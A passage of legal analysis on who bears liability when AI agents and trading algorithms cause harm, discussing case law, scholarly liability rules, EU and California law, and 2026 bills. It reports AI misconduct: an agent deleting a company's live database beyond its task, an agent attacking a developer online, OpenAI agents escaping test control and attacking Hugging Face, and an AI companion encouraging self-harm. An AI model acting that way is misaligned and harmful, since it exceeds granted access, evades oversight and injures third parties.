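The court rejected that defence by four judges to one. The majority held that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contracts, since 10 bitcoin was exactly the price at which the trades went through. The majority also considered what B2C2 knew. Because both sides' programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, it looked to the programmer's state of mind from the time he wrote the program until the contract was formed. It asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken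 trader would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he set that price to exploit such a mistake. It found that the evidence did not show this.

Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Any human trader who saw that price would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong. Lord Mance did not think B2C2 should be better off because it had replaced a human trader with a program.

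The majority's test works well enough for Boonen, because he chose the figure of 10 himself and a court could ask him why. A learning system might arrive at the same price without anyone having chosen it. Its developers would know that it sometimes produces odd prices, but they would not have thought about this one. The programmer may also have no part in the contract. Boonen was B2C2's director as well as the designer of its software, so it was easy to attribute his knowledge to the company. If a small shop rents a model from a large developer, it would be odd to decide what the shop knew by questioning the developer's engineers.

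A court could instead look at what the user knew when she gave the software its task. But she may have known almost nothing, and she would benefit from investigating the system less, unless the court also asked what she should have found out. UNCITRAL considered a general rule on state of mind while drafting the Model Law. One suggestion was to infer a party's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which it was put into operation. The drafters dropped the idea and left the matter to judges. Article 8 therefore does not settle *Quoine*, because its second condition also depends on what B2C2 knew or should have known.

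A shopping agent built on a language model might log the sentence "This price is probably a mistake, so I should buy quickly." If the law treats the software as only a tool, the user knew nothing of the mistake, because a tool has no knowledge to pass on. But agency law normally treats a principal as knowing what her agent knows about the task, so under that law the logged sentence could be enough to defeat the purchase. This is an advantage of treating software as an agent, although a court would have to accept the log as evidence of what the software knew, and such logs are not always accurate.

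Lord Mance's test avoids most of these difficulties. The court asks only what a reasonable person would have thought of the trade, so it does not matter who wrote the software or whether anybody can explain the price it set. It is the better test for learning systems, although traders could not be sure that a very profitable trade would stand.

The exchange could have avoided much of the argument with a clear contract term. UNCITRAL notes that the rules of algorithmic trading platforms may allow erroneous transactions to be reversed, and article 8 preserves such rules. Quoine had claimed such a power in a document on its website, but the trial judge held that the document was not part of the contract with B2C2.

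### The airline and its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot answered a customer on behalf of the airline that had deployed it. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt visited the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at once and apply for the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, which allowed no refund for completed travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer, flew, and applied for the refund, but Air Canada refused it.

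The airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for the chatbot's information, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. As Frankfurt Kurnit explain, the tribunal thought a company was responsible for information on its site, whether from a static page or a chatbot. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, which came to a little over 800 with interest and fees.

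The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and Moffatt had lost money by reasonably relying on it. It did not hold that the chatbot had changed the terms of his ticket, though people often cite the case as one in which an airline had to honour its chatbot's promise. The difference affects what a customer can claim. If a chatbot wrongly promises a free upgrade, a customer who proves a contract can claim the value of the upgrade, but one who proves only misrepresentation would normally have to show what he lost by believing the promise, which may be nothing.

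Either route would probably have bound Air Canada if Moffatt had argued his case in contract. The airline was using the chatbot to inform its customers, so attribution is easy. It had also put the chatbot on its own website, which is a strong basis for apparent authority. Heyneman had done nothing so public. Companies that place software in front of customers should therefore expect to lose such cases more often than individuals who use an agent to deal with strangers. *Moffatt* is a small-claims decision, though, which other courts do not have to follow.

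### Agents that shop for consumers

The law is less clear when the software belongs to the customer. Frankfurt Kurnit wrote in 2026 that it was unsettled when a shopping agent has authority to bind the consumer who uses it. The firm expects courts to consider how she set it up and whether it prompted her to confirm. It is also doubtful that she had notice of a shop's terms of use if her agent clicked "I accept" on a page she never saw, although the shop has no other customer to notify. In late 2026, Blycha and colleagues still treated the position of an agent that exceeds its authority as an open question.

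One prominent American ruling on shopping agents concerned computer access rather than contract law. In March 2026 a federal court in California provisionally barred Perplexity's Comet agent from shopping in customers' Amazon accounts. The customers had given Comet permission to log in, but Amazon had not, and the court thought Amazon would probably win under the laws against unauthorised computer access. The case then went to the federal appeals court. If the reasoning holds, a shop may be able to refuse a shopper's software even when she has given it all the authority that contract law requires.

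Businesses that trade with each other regularly can settle many of these points in advance. The European Law Institute, a private body that proposes legal reforms, adopted model rules on consumers' digital assistants in 2025. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms that companies could put into their own agreements, though the Institute had not approved the draft when it circulated in May. A manufacturer and its supplier could, for example, agree that no automated order above 50,000 euros is binding until a named employee confirms it. Heyneman and the Davos organisers had no earlier agreement that could have included such a term.

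## Should the person who delegated the task pay for the harm?

Even if Heyneman has no contract with the Davos organisers, they could argue that his agent harmed them, for instance by leading them to turn away another sponsor, and that they should be compensated. To win an ordinary negligence claim against Heyneman, they would have to prove that he himself was careless, perhaps because he let the agent negotiate overnight without a spending limit. Beckers and Teubner want to remove that requirement and make whoever delegates a task to an algorithm liable for its wrongful decisions, much as an employer is liable for an employee's.

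### Five conditions

Beckers and Teubner's rule applies when:

1. A person or organisation delegates a task to an algorithm.
2. The task requires the algorithm to make autonomous decisions.
3. The algorithm acts wrongfully in a way that a programmer could not foresee or explain.
4. Its action breaches a duty of care under a contract or under tort law, the law of civil wrongs.
5. The claimant can prove that the action caused the damage.

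Only the user is then liable, as principal. The claimant can recover whatever contract or tort law normally allows, which Beckers and Teubner say must include financial loss as well as injury and property damage. The Davos organisers might still fail in an American court, because their loss is purely financial.

The rule is harsher on users than negligence, because a user who took every precaution still has to pay, but milder than strict liability, because the user pays only if the algorithm did something wrong. Beckers and Teubner think strict liability would go much too far in a case about lost investments, since the principal would have to pay for every financial loss the algorithm caused, even when it acted lawfully.

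The third condition could cause trouble in practice, because a developer's normally embarrassing admission that nobody can explain its program's behaviour would help shift liability to the user. Beckers and Teubner would still hold the developer to product liability for the risks of programming, manufacturing and monitoring the software. The user is "exclusively" liable only for the algorithm's own wrong decisions. A claimant who cannot tell whether a defect or a wrong decision harmed her would probably have to sue both the developer and the user.

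### The investor, the fund and K1

Beckers and Teubner apply their rule to the losses of Samathur Li, the Hong Kong investor. They describe a $23 million claim by Li against Costa, the broker who offered him the trading system K1. But Costa's firm, the investment manager Tyndaris, sued first. According to *AI-powered investments* (2019) by Simmons & Simmons, who had read the parties' pleadings, Tyndaris sued VWM, a company on Li's side of the dispute, in the English High Court for about $3 million in unpaid fees. VWM counterclaimed for its trading losses of about $22 million.

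VWM argued that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do. Financial Advisor's *Who to Take to Court When a Robot Loses Your Fortune* describes a disagreement over when K1 would trade. K1 made a single trade in the morning if it detected a clear signal, and on some days it made none. Li claimed he had expected it to trade at the best moments throughout the day. Costa's lawyers replied that Costa had described trading on several signals as something for the future.

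A court could have decided that claim by examining what Tyndaris told its client, without asking whether K1 had traded badly. The pleadings also raised the questions of whether Tyndaris had acted as a prudent professional manager and how much human intervention was appropriate. The parties settled in May 2020, so no court answered any of these questions, according to Collyer Bristow's *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025).

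The pleadings help clarify whether K1 or a human set the stop-loss level that triggered the sale. Simmons & Simmons report that K1 was supposed to set these levels itself, which supports treating the order as the algorithm's decision.

Most of the five conditions are then easy to apply. Tyndaris delegated the trading to K1, which had to choose the trades and the stop-loss levels. If nobody at 42.cx, the Austrian company that developed K1, could have foreseen or explained its choice, and VWM could prove that the choice caused the loss, the remaining condition is that K1 breached a duty of care. Beckers and Teubner call the stop-loss order "an unlawful decision by the algorithm", but they do not explain what was wrong with it. A stop-loss order is meant to sell at a loss to avoid a larger one. Investment managers generally have to use reasonable care and skill, but this duty does not require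 them to guarantee a profit. Beckers and Teubner accept elsewhere in their article that investors should not be compensated for a loss caused merely by market volatility. So VWM would have had to show that K1 set the stop-loss level carelessly, and a court could not decide that without some idea of what a careful K1 would have done.

### What would careful software have done?

Beckers and Teubner expect liability law to develop standards of care for algorithmic decisions, but they do not propose one. A court could ask whether a human who did the same thing would have been careless, which O'Keefe calls the fictive approach. This works for the Davos agent, because a human assistant who promised 24,000 francs of her client's money without asking him would have been careless. It works less well for K1, because VWM had asked for a fund that would trade without human intervention, free of emotion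 and bias, so it would be odd to fault K1 for not trading like a human.

In *The Reasonable Algorithm* (2018), the legal scholar Karni Chagal-Feferkorn proposed a reasonableness standard for software itself. When a doctor and a diagnostic program make the same mistake and harm a patient in the same way, she argues, it is anomalous to judge the doctor by whether he acted reasonably and the program by product liability rules. Ryan Abbott made a narrower proposal in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018). If a supplier can show that its machine is safer than a reasonable person, the supplier should be liable only for negligence, and courts should look at what the machine did rather than how it was designed. Abbott would go further once machines are generally safer than people, and judge people by the standard of the machine.

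Both proposals leave open whether to judge software by its record or by the act that did the harm. Suppose a human clerk makes four serious errors in a thousand hotel bookings and a program makes two, but one of the program's errors is booking a room in the wrong country, which no clerk would do. The program was plainly careless in that booking, even though its overall record is better than the clerk's.

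Courts normally judge people by the individual act, so thirty years of safe driving do not excuse a driver who runs a red light. Judging software the same way fits Beckers and Teubner's fourth condition, which refers to an action and not to an average. It also need not discourage people from switching to safer software, because a user whose program makes half as many errors pays for half as many. But it does not help much with K1, since nobody can tell from a single bad day whether a stop-loss level was careless. A court would need to know how similar systems set their levels, and in a new field there may be few to compare.

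Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard is, despite its name, a standard for developers. It would require them to build in four things:

- a request for confirmation before any high-risk step, with a description of what the agent is about to do
- information about sources and uncertainty whenever a person might rely on the agent's advice
- periodic checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal
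- tamper-evident records

Yao's main argument for this standard is that a court can apply it without knowing much about machine learning. Judges and juries would look for particular features instead of deciding whether an output was reasonable. In the Davos case, for example, they could see from the log that the agent had never asked Heyneman to approve the payment.

However, an agent can have all four features and still choose badly. K1 could have kept perfect records, reported its uncertainty and still set a foolish stop-loss level. The standard is therefore a good basis for a claim against a developer. But Beckers and Teubner's rule requires a court to decide whether the software breached a duty of care, and the court cannot use the standard to decide that.

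### The user, the deployer or the developer?

Beckers and Teubner argue that the user should pay because she chose to delegate. Other scholars find this unfair and would prefer to treat the manufacturer as the principal, or the company that keeps supplying updates after the sale. Beckers and Teubner reply that each party creates a different kind of risk and should pay only for its own. The producer would pay for bad programming, and the user for the risk of dividing work between herself and an algorithm.

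That user is not always easy to identify. VWM delegated its investments to Tyndaris, which delegated the trading to K1. VWM had deliberately sought a fund run by an algorithm, so it too had chosen to leave the decisions to software. Beckers and Teubner treat Tyndaris, the broker, as the principal because K1 was performing the broker's contractual duties. The same reasoning sensibly makes a travel site the principal if it promises to book a trip and uses software to do it, and makes the traveller the principal if she runs her own agent.

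But the traveller has accepted the risk in a much weaker sense than Tyndaris did. An investment manager can test a system, negotiate with its developer and cover expected losses through its fees, while the traveller can do little more than read the reviews. She also recovers nothing under the rule when she suffers the loss herself, because she is the person liable. Under the same rule, PocketOS, whose agent deleted its live database, would have to pay the car rental firms for any losses they could prove, and would need another basis for a claim against the companies behind the agent.

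Yao places liability on the developer or deployer more often, by applying the control test that courts use to distinguish employees from independent contractors. A principal who controls how the work is done is an employer and is liable for the worker's wrongs, while one who specifies only the result has hired a contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's careless methods. If a homeowner hires a roofing firm and its ladder falls on a passer-by, the firm pays. Heyneman asked for a result and left the methods to his agent, so in Yao's view he resembles the homeowner. Liability should instead fall on whoever let the agent negotiate without a spending cap or a confirmation step, although Heyneman would share it if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to make payments.

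This test has the drawback of protecting inattentive users more than attentive ones. A user who directs every step controls the methods and is therefore liable, while one who types a single sentence and leaves the system to run is not liable. Yao softens this by reducing protection for users who knowingly relax their control, but that applies only to users who understand what they are giving up.

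The control test is also not enough to justify holding the developer liable as if it were the contractor. If roofers drop a ladder, the homeowner's lack of control over them is no reason to hold the ladder's manufacturer liable. The manufacturer is liable only if the ladder was defective. Yao therefore has to show that the agent's design was defective, for instance because it lacked a spending cap. A claimant who can show this has a claim against the developer whether or not the user resembles an employer.

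In *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021), the corporate law scholar Mihailis Diamantis instead compares software with an employee. Companies are liable for what their employees do, he explains, because they control them, benefit from their work and are best placed to train, monitor and discipline them. He thinks the same reasons apply to a company's algorithms. But courts assume that a company acts only through human beings, so a firm that replaces a clerk with software may escape liability for the kind of mistakes the clerk used to make.

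One of his examples is Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian whom a self-driving Uber car hit and killed in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. If the software had counted as Uber's employee, prosecutors could have treated its driving as the company's own act, though they would still have had to prove recklessness.

A later article, *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022), defines an employed algorithm as one that a company substantially controls and substantially benefits from. A retailer that runs its own pricing software for profit fits this definition well. In the Davos case, the likelier employer is the company that ran the agent and charged for it, because Heyneman was a private individual. K1's employer is harder to identify, because Tyndaris hoped to earn fees from it and could stop it trading, while 42.cx had built it and may have been the only company able to correct it. *Vicarious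 Liability for AI* (Diamantis, 2023) sets out criteria that a good liability model should meet and finds that most available models fail them.

The best argument for holding developers liable is that they can prevent some errors with far less effort than anyone else. A developer can protect every customer at once by adding a spending cap, whereas ten thousand customers who each read their agent's messages would spend a great deal of time and still miss things. But users can take some precautions themselves, such as not giving the agent passwords that grant broad access. Neither the developer nor the user should escape liability merely because the other could also have prevented the loss.

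### When software abandons the task

Employers pay for only some of the harm their employees cause during working hours. If a delivery driver leaves his route to buy a sandwich and hits a cyclist on the way, his employer is still liable. Lawyers call this small departure from the job a detour. If he takes the van to the coast to visit friends, he is on a frolic, which means he has left the job for purposes of his own, and his employer is no longer liable.

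Yao compares software that drifts from its user's aims to an employee on a frolic, meaning one who has left the employer's business to pursue their own. Yao would end the user's liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a design defect, because it built a system that could abandon the user's plan without checking with anyone. This would protect the family of someone whom an AI companion had encouraged to harm himself, since nobody could sensibly treat him as the principal who should pay.

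The comparison is imperfect, because the driver went to the coast for his own enjoyment. Software has no such motive, so a court would have to judge a frolic entirely by how far the software had strayed from its task. Courts also read an employee's job broadly. Diamantis points out that employees can be acting within the scope of their employment even when they disobey orders. The coding agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh had permission to blog about its work, so a court might well see the attack as a detour and hold the operator liable. Yao would base the operator's share of liability on how much freedom the operator had knowingly given the agent and whether the operator had ignored warning signs.

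Beckers and Teubner's five conditions require the user to have delegated a task, but not that the algorithm was carrying out that task when it did the harm, so they contain no exception for a frolic. Taken literally, the rule would make users pay even for harm done by software that was no longer serving their aims. Some limit seems necessary, and the requirement that the two chains of action be interdependent might provide one.

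The legal scholar David Vladeck doubted that the most advanced machines would have a principal. In *Machines Without Principals* (2014), he argued, in Yao's summary, that such machines undermine the usual assumptions about principals and agents so thoroughly that strict liability may be the only stable solution. If a driverless car brakes too late for reasons that nobody can explain, and its passenger chose only the destination, it seems artificial to call the car the passenger's agent, and an investigation may not find anyone who made a mistake. Strict liability would compensate the injured person without anyone having to find a mistake or set a standard of care for software. However, the liable party would also have to pay for accidents that no amount of care would have prevented.

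### What different rules do to a user's decisions

The liability rule affects how people use software as well as who pays for the harm. Suppose a company gives software 1,000 tasks a month. Each task has a 0.2% chance of an error that costs an outsider $10,000, so the company can expect two errors and $20,000 of harm a month. A check that costs $5,000 a month would halve the errors. The software is worth $12,000 a month to the company before it pays for the check or any harm.

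| Average month | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the check | $0 | $5,000 |
| Harm to outsiders | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Total cost | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| Company's gain if liable only for negligence | $2,000 at most | $7,000 |
| Company's gain if it pays for every error | −$8,000 | −$3,000 |

A company that is liable only for negligence will run the check. Because the check costs $5,000 and prevents $10,000 of harm, a court would probably find the company careless if it skipped the check, and the company would have to pay for at least the harm the check would have prevented. Once it runs the check, it owes nothing for the remaining errors, so it makes $7,000 a month and keeps using the software while outsiders lose $10,000. If it had to pay for every error, it would lose $3,000 a month even with the check, so it would stop using the software. Stopping is better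 overall because the software brings in $12,000 a month but costs the company and outsiders $15,000 in total. Under negligence liability, the company has no reason to count the outsiders' remaining losses when deciding whether to use the software at all.

Beckers and Teubner's rule falls between the two, because the user pays only for errors that breach a duty of care. If courts found 60% of the errors wrongful, whether or not the company ran the check, the company would run it. It would pay $5,000 for the check and $6,000 in compensation, leaving a profit of $1,000. It would stop using the software only if courts found more than 70% of the errors wrongful. The standard of care, which is still unsettled, can therefore determine whether a company uses the software.

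A developer that is not liable for errors still has a reason to reduce them if customers can tell which software is safer. Suppose the developer in the example could halve the errors by spending $1,000 a month on each customer. The total cost would fall to $11,000 without the company's check, which would now save no more than it cost, and the software would be worth using after all. A company that pays for every error would be willing to pay up to $2,000 a month more for the better software, which would give the developer a reason to improve it. Public comparisons such as Gray Swan's may help customers a little in judging safety. If customers cannot tell which software is safer, making the developer liable gives it a more direct reason to spend the $1,000.

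### Users who cannot pay

All of this assumes that the company can pay. Suppose instead that its owner withdraws the profits as they arrive, leaving only $4,000 that a court could reach. The company cannot lose more than that, however many errors it makes. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a month is about 86% without the check and 63% with it, so the company's expected payments are about $3,460 without the check and $2,530 with it. It will not spend $5,000 to save $930, so it keeps operating without the check, and outsiders bear more than $16,000 of harm in an average month. A stricter rule would not change this decision, because the company still could not lose more than $4,000.

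The law could require such a company to buy insurance before it uses the software. An insurer that could verify the check would have to charge at least $10,000 a month if the company ran it and $20,000 if it didn't. The company would then face the full cost of its errors every month and would stop, as a company with money would. If the insurer could not verify the check, it would have to charge everyone for the higher risk, and nobody would have a financial reason to run the check. This is moral hazard again. Yao suggests that insurers could deal with it by studying the agent's logs and charging less for systems with confirmation steps and similar safeguards. In 2019 Simmons & Simmons predicted that insurers' conditions might come to set the standards for testing AI.

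Insurance is also useful to users who can pay. With the check, a company can expect one error a month on average, but in about 8% of months it will have three or more and lose at least $30,000. A small firm might not survive such a month. Yao reports that insurers have begun to sell policies written for AI liability.

An insurer can offer such a policy at a steady price if its customers tend to have losses at different times. That may not hold for software, because thousands of customers may rely on the same model, and a faulty update could cause the same error for all of them on the same day. The insurer would have to keep a very large reserve or cap its payouts, and a cap would leave some victims without full compensation.

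## What does the law in force say about harm done by autonomous software?

California has removed one defence from anyone who builds or uses AI, and the European Union has extended product liability to software. Neither has adopted Beckers and Teubner's rule that users should pay for their algorithms' wrongful decisions. Injured people still have a lot to prove under both laws, and neither law would help the Davos organisers much.

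### California removes a defence

California's Assembly Bill 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies when someone sues a defendant who developed, modified or used AI, claiming that the AI harmed them. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, the defendant may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

Under the section, defendants in California can no longer use an argument that seems to follow from the two-chain thesis. If software makes its own decisions, its user could argue that the software's chain of action caused the harm and hers did not. Air Canada came close to this argument when it suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

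But even without that defence, a defendant is liable only if the claimant can prove grounds for suing, usually negligence under California's older rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A user who took every reasonable precaution should therefore win in California, though she could lose under Beckers and Teubner's rule.

Defendants also keep every other affirmative defence, meaning a reason for escaping liability even if the claimant's account is true. The California Legislature amended the bill in September 2025 to make this clear. Suppose a car rental firm sued PocketOS in California because a coding agent had deleted its reservations. PocketOS could not argue that the agent had acted on its own, but it could still bring evidence about three things:

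- **Causation**: the rental firm would have lost the bookings anyway, perhaps because its own website was down that weekend.
- **Foreseeability**: no reasonable company would have expected an agent working in a trial copy of the system to reach the live database.
- **Comparative fault**: other companies share the blame, for instance Railway, whose system deleted the data without asking for confirmation.

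The argument that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do is very close to the forbidden defence that the agent acted on its own, and the two will often rest on the same evidence. Much depends on how precisely a court expects the defendant to have foreseen the event. Nobody could have predicted that this agent would find this token on that particular day, but a software company could arguably have expected an agent with broad access to delete something important sooner or later. In negligence cases, courts commonly ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. If they require more precision when AI is involved, defendants will be able to make what is in effect the forbidden defence by arguing that the harm was unforeseeable.

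Comparative fault lets a jury divide blame by percentage. It might assign 40% to PocketOS, 35% to Railway and 25% to the company behind Cursor. It probably could not assign a share to the model, because that would allow the defence that the law prohibits and nobody would pay that share. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems fair, because it limits blame to people and companies but does little to settle which of them should pay.

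### Software as a product in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces 1985 rules that left it unclear whether software was a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Older software stays under the old rules until it is substantially modified. An update or an AI system's continuous learning can be such a modification, so a booking agent launched in 2025 could come under the new rules without anyone selling a new version.

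Software now counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's laptop or on a company's servers, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The Directive exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. It also excludes information, such as the text of an e-book. That exclusion could cause trouble with chatbots, which are software but give answers that look a lot like information. If someone eats a poisonous mushroom because a chatbot called it safe, the manufacturer may argue that the software worked and only the information was wrong.

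A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The manufacturer's care is irrelevant, so a court does not have to decide what careful software would have done. The court considers how people, including inattentive ones, could be expected to use the product, what other products they might connect it to, and whether it can keep learning after it is sold. A warning alone does not make a dangerous product safe.

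According to the Directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable when that behaviour causes harm, whereas unpredictability helps the developer under Beckers and Teubner's rule.

Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge available while the product was under their control, though member states may remove this defence for certain types of product. AI developers will probably rely on it when they cannot explain what their models did. It should fail if the defect is a general tendency, because a developer who cannot predict which file an agent will delete may still know from testing that it sometimes deletes files it should leave alone. The defence is more plausible for a kind of behaviour that no researcher had seen.

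A manufacturer can normally also avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software or updates still within its control, as will usually be the case for a company that runs an AI agent on its own servers and updates it every few weeks.

### Help with proof

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A claimant who has seen only a chat window could hardly do this alone. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and to present it in a form she can understand.

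The court must presume that the product was defective if:

1. the company fails to disclose the evidence
2. the product breaks a mandatory safety rule that is meant to prevent this kind of damage
3. the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use.

A product that lacks legally required logs falls under the second of these, which partly addresses Yao's worry about firms that control the records. The court also presumes causation if the claimant establishes a defect and her damage is of a kind that such defects typically cause.

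The most useful presumption for people harmed by AI applies when proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, for example because the case depends on how a machine learning system works. The claimant then need only show that a defect is likely, or that it is a likely cause of the damage. She does not have to explain how the system works, or even how this makes her case hard to prove. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, so a developer with good records and thorough tests can still win.

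### Which losses count?

Only individuals can recover compensation under the Directive, and only for certain kinds of damage. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers the loss of data that the owner did not use professionally, and damage to property unless the owner used it only for professional purposes. If an agent wipes a family's photographs, the family can claim the cost of restoring them, but may have nothing to claim if a free backup exists.

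Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves give rise to a claim. Most of the incidents that have made AI agents notorious therefore fall outside the Directive:

- The Davos organisers' loss was purely financial.
- Samathur Li's trading losses were purely financial too.
- PocketOS and its customers are businesses and lost professional data.
- Job applicants with complaints like Derek Mobley's would be alleging discrimination.

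The family of a man whom an AI companion had encouraged to harm himself would have a much better case, if the court treated the companion's messages as the behaviour of defective software rather than mere information. The Directive is mainly about safety, and an office assistant's typical mistake is expensive but not dangerous.

### Who pays under the Directive?

Under the Directive, the manufacturer of a booking agent is liable, but the traveller who gives the agent its task normally is not. A company that puts its own name on software someone else built counts as a manufacturer, so a travel site that rents a model and sells the result as its own booking agent would be one. The model's developer could also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the injured person can sue its importer.

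She can claim the full amount from any of these companies and leave them to settle the shares among themselves. They owe her the full amount even if a third party, such as a careless user, contributed to the damage, but they can reduce it if she, or someone she is responsible for, was at fault. They cannot exclude liability to her in their terms of service. If the Directive covers her loss, it therefore helps her much more than AB 316 would when she does not know which company made the mistake.

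### What remains for national law

In February 2025 the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive. That left the product rules as the EU's main standard for AI-related liability, according to Lexis+'s *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the EU Product Liability Directive)*. For claims based on fault, the proposal would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had led to the system's output. Without it, someone who accuses a user or deployer of carelessness has to rely on national rules of proof.

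National law also governs contract claims and every loss that the Directive leaves out, so the result can differ between countries. German tort law compensates purely financial loss only in limited circumstances, while French law has no such general restriction. Organisers who turned away a sponsor because of somebody's AI agent might therefore have a better chance of recovering the lost money under French law.

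National courts can still hold companies liable for text their software generates. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. As in the Air Canada decision, the company was liable for text that no employee had written. The German court ruled before the new Directive applied, so people harmed by AI-generated text may have a remedy even if judges later classify such text as information.

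### Computer crime without a criminal

A different problem arises in American law when an AI agent breaks into somebody's computer. The central offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute against hacking, require a person to access a computer intentionally and without authorisation, or to damage one intentionally. A less serious offence covers reckless damage, but the access must still have been intentional.

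In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's employees intended to run the test, but the agents chose the target. A prosecutor would need to show that a person intended the break-in, and anyone involved may not have. 葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that existing law makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for what AI agents do, especially for computer crimes without human intent.

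The statute is easier to apply when a company intends its software to go where the owner doesn't want it. Perplexity designed its Comet agent to log in to customers' Amazon accounts, so Amazon could easily point to an intention. The statute is harder to apply when software pursuing a goal set by its principal chooses an illegal method.

Diamantis's proposal to treat a company's software as its employee would not supply the missing state of mind. O'Keefe and his co-authors would look for it in the software's own dispositions. Congress has taken up neither idea, and for now the requirement of intent favours companies that know little about what their agents are doing. (A court can treat someone who deliberately avoids learning the truth as if they knew it, but ordinary inattention is not enough for that.)

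### The bills of 2026

By 1 October 2026, the day after the Senate hearing, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. In 葉's account, an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

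The developer's part of the bill would largely remove the problem of intent. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they attacked Hugging Face, so it could hardly deny knowing about those skills, and the trial would be about its safeguards. The operator's part would change less, because few users, and almost none like the traveller, know in advance that their agent will behave recklessly.

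Hawley argues that companies will take more care over safety if they have to pay for the damage. Murphy wants executives to face possible prison sentences. Their case is strongest for developers, who can add a safeguard once and protect everyone. But "should have known" is a negligence standard, and a prison sentence usually requires more than negligence. The bill could also worry companies that build hacking agents for defence, because those agents have to be good at hacking. Developers who publish their models' weights would also be in a difficult position, since users can remove the safeguards and run the model where the developer cannot monitor it.

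Hawley's call for new rules put him at odds with much of his party and with the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The administration prefers lawsuits. One advantage is that a court can examine what went wrong, while a legislator has to guess which precautions next year's models will need. But lawsuits come after the harm, and a victim can win only if existing law gives her a claim. After the attack on Hugging Face, lawyers doubted that it did.

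On 7 October Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Third parties need this help more than users do, because they have no contract with the developer and American courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses caused by negligence. But a developer may know nothing about how a distant customer has set up its model, and might respond to the risk of being sued by raising prices or refusing to supply small firms.

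Other members of Congress would rather regulate agents before they do harm. In September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced a bill to create security standards for AI agents (Sabin 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents that operate like fiduciaries (CBS News, *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*). His idea would bring the duty of loyalty into federal law without first deciding whether software can be a legal agent. It might cover shopping software that favours its deployer's partners, which liability for hacking would not.

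A comprehensive AI bill was still pending in Congress in mid-November, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported it (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). On 2 December, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) still found essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, without waiting for Congress, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two old bodies of law that do not require anyone to have intended a break-in.

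California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and misleading business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, but removed safeguards during tests and missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring described in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. This approach lets the state measure OpenAI's conduct against its promises, so the court need not work out what a careful AI laboratory would do. The drawback is that a company that had promised less would be harder to sue.

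The state's other theory is public nuisance, which covers conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community, such as polluting a river. A court can order the defendant to remove the danger, and California wants such an order. OpenAI could reply that a past attack on one company is not a public nuisance. Bonta answers that the danger continues, because OpenAI has told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint describes a threat to any computer connected to the internet.

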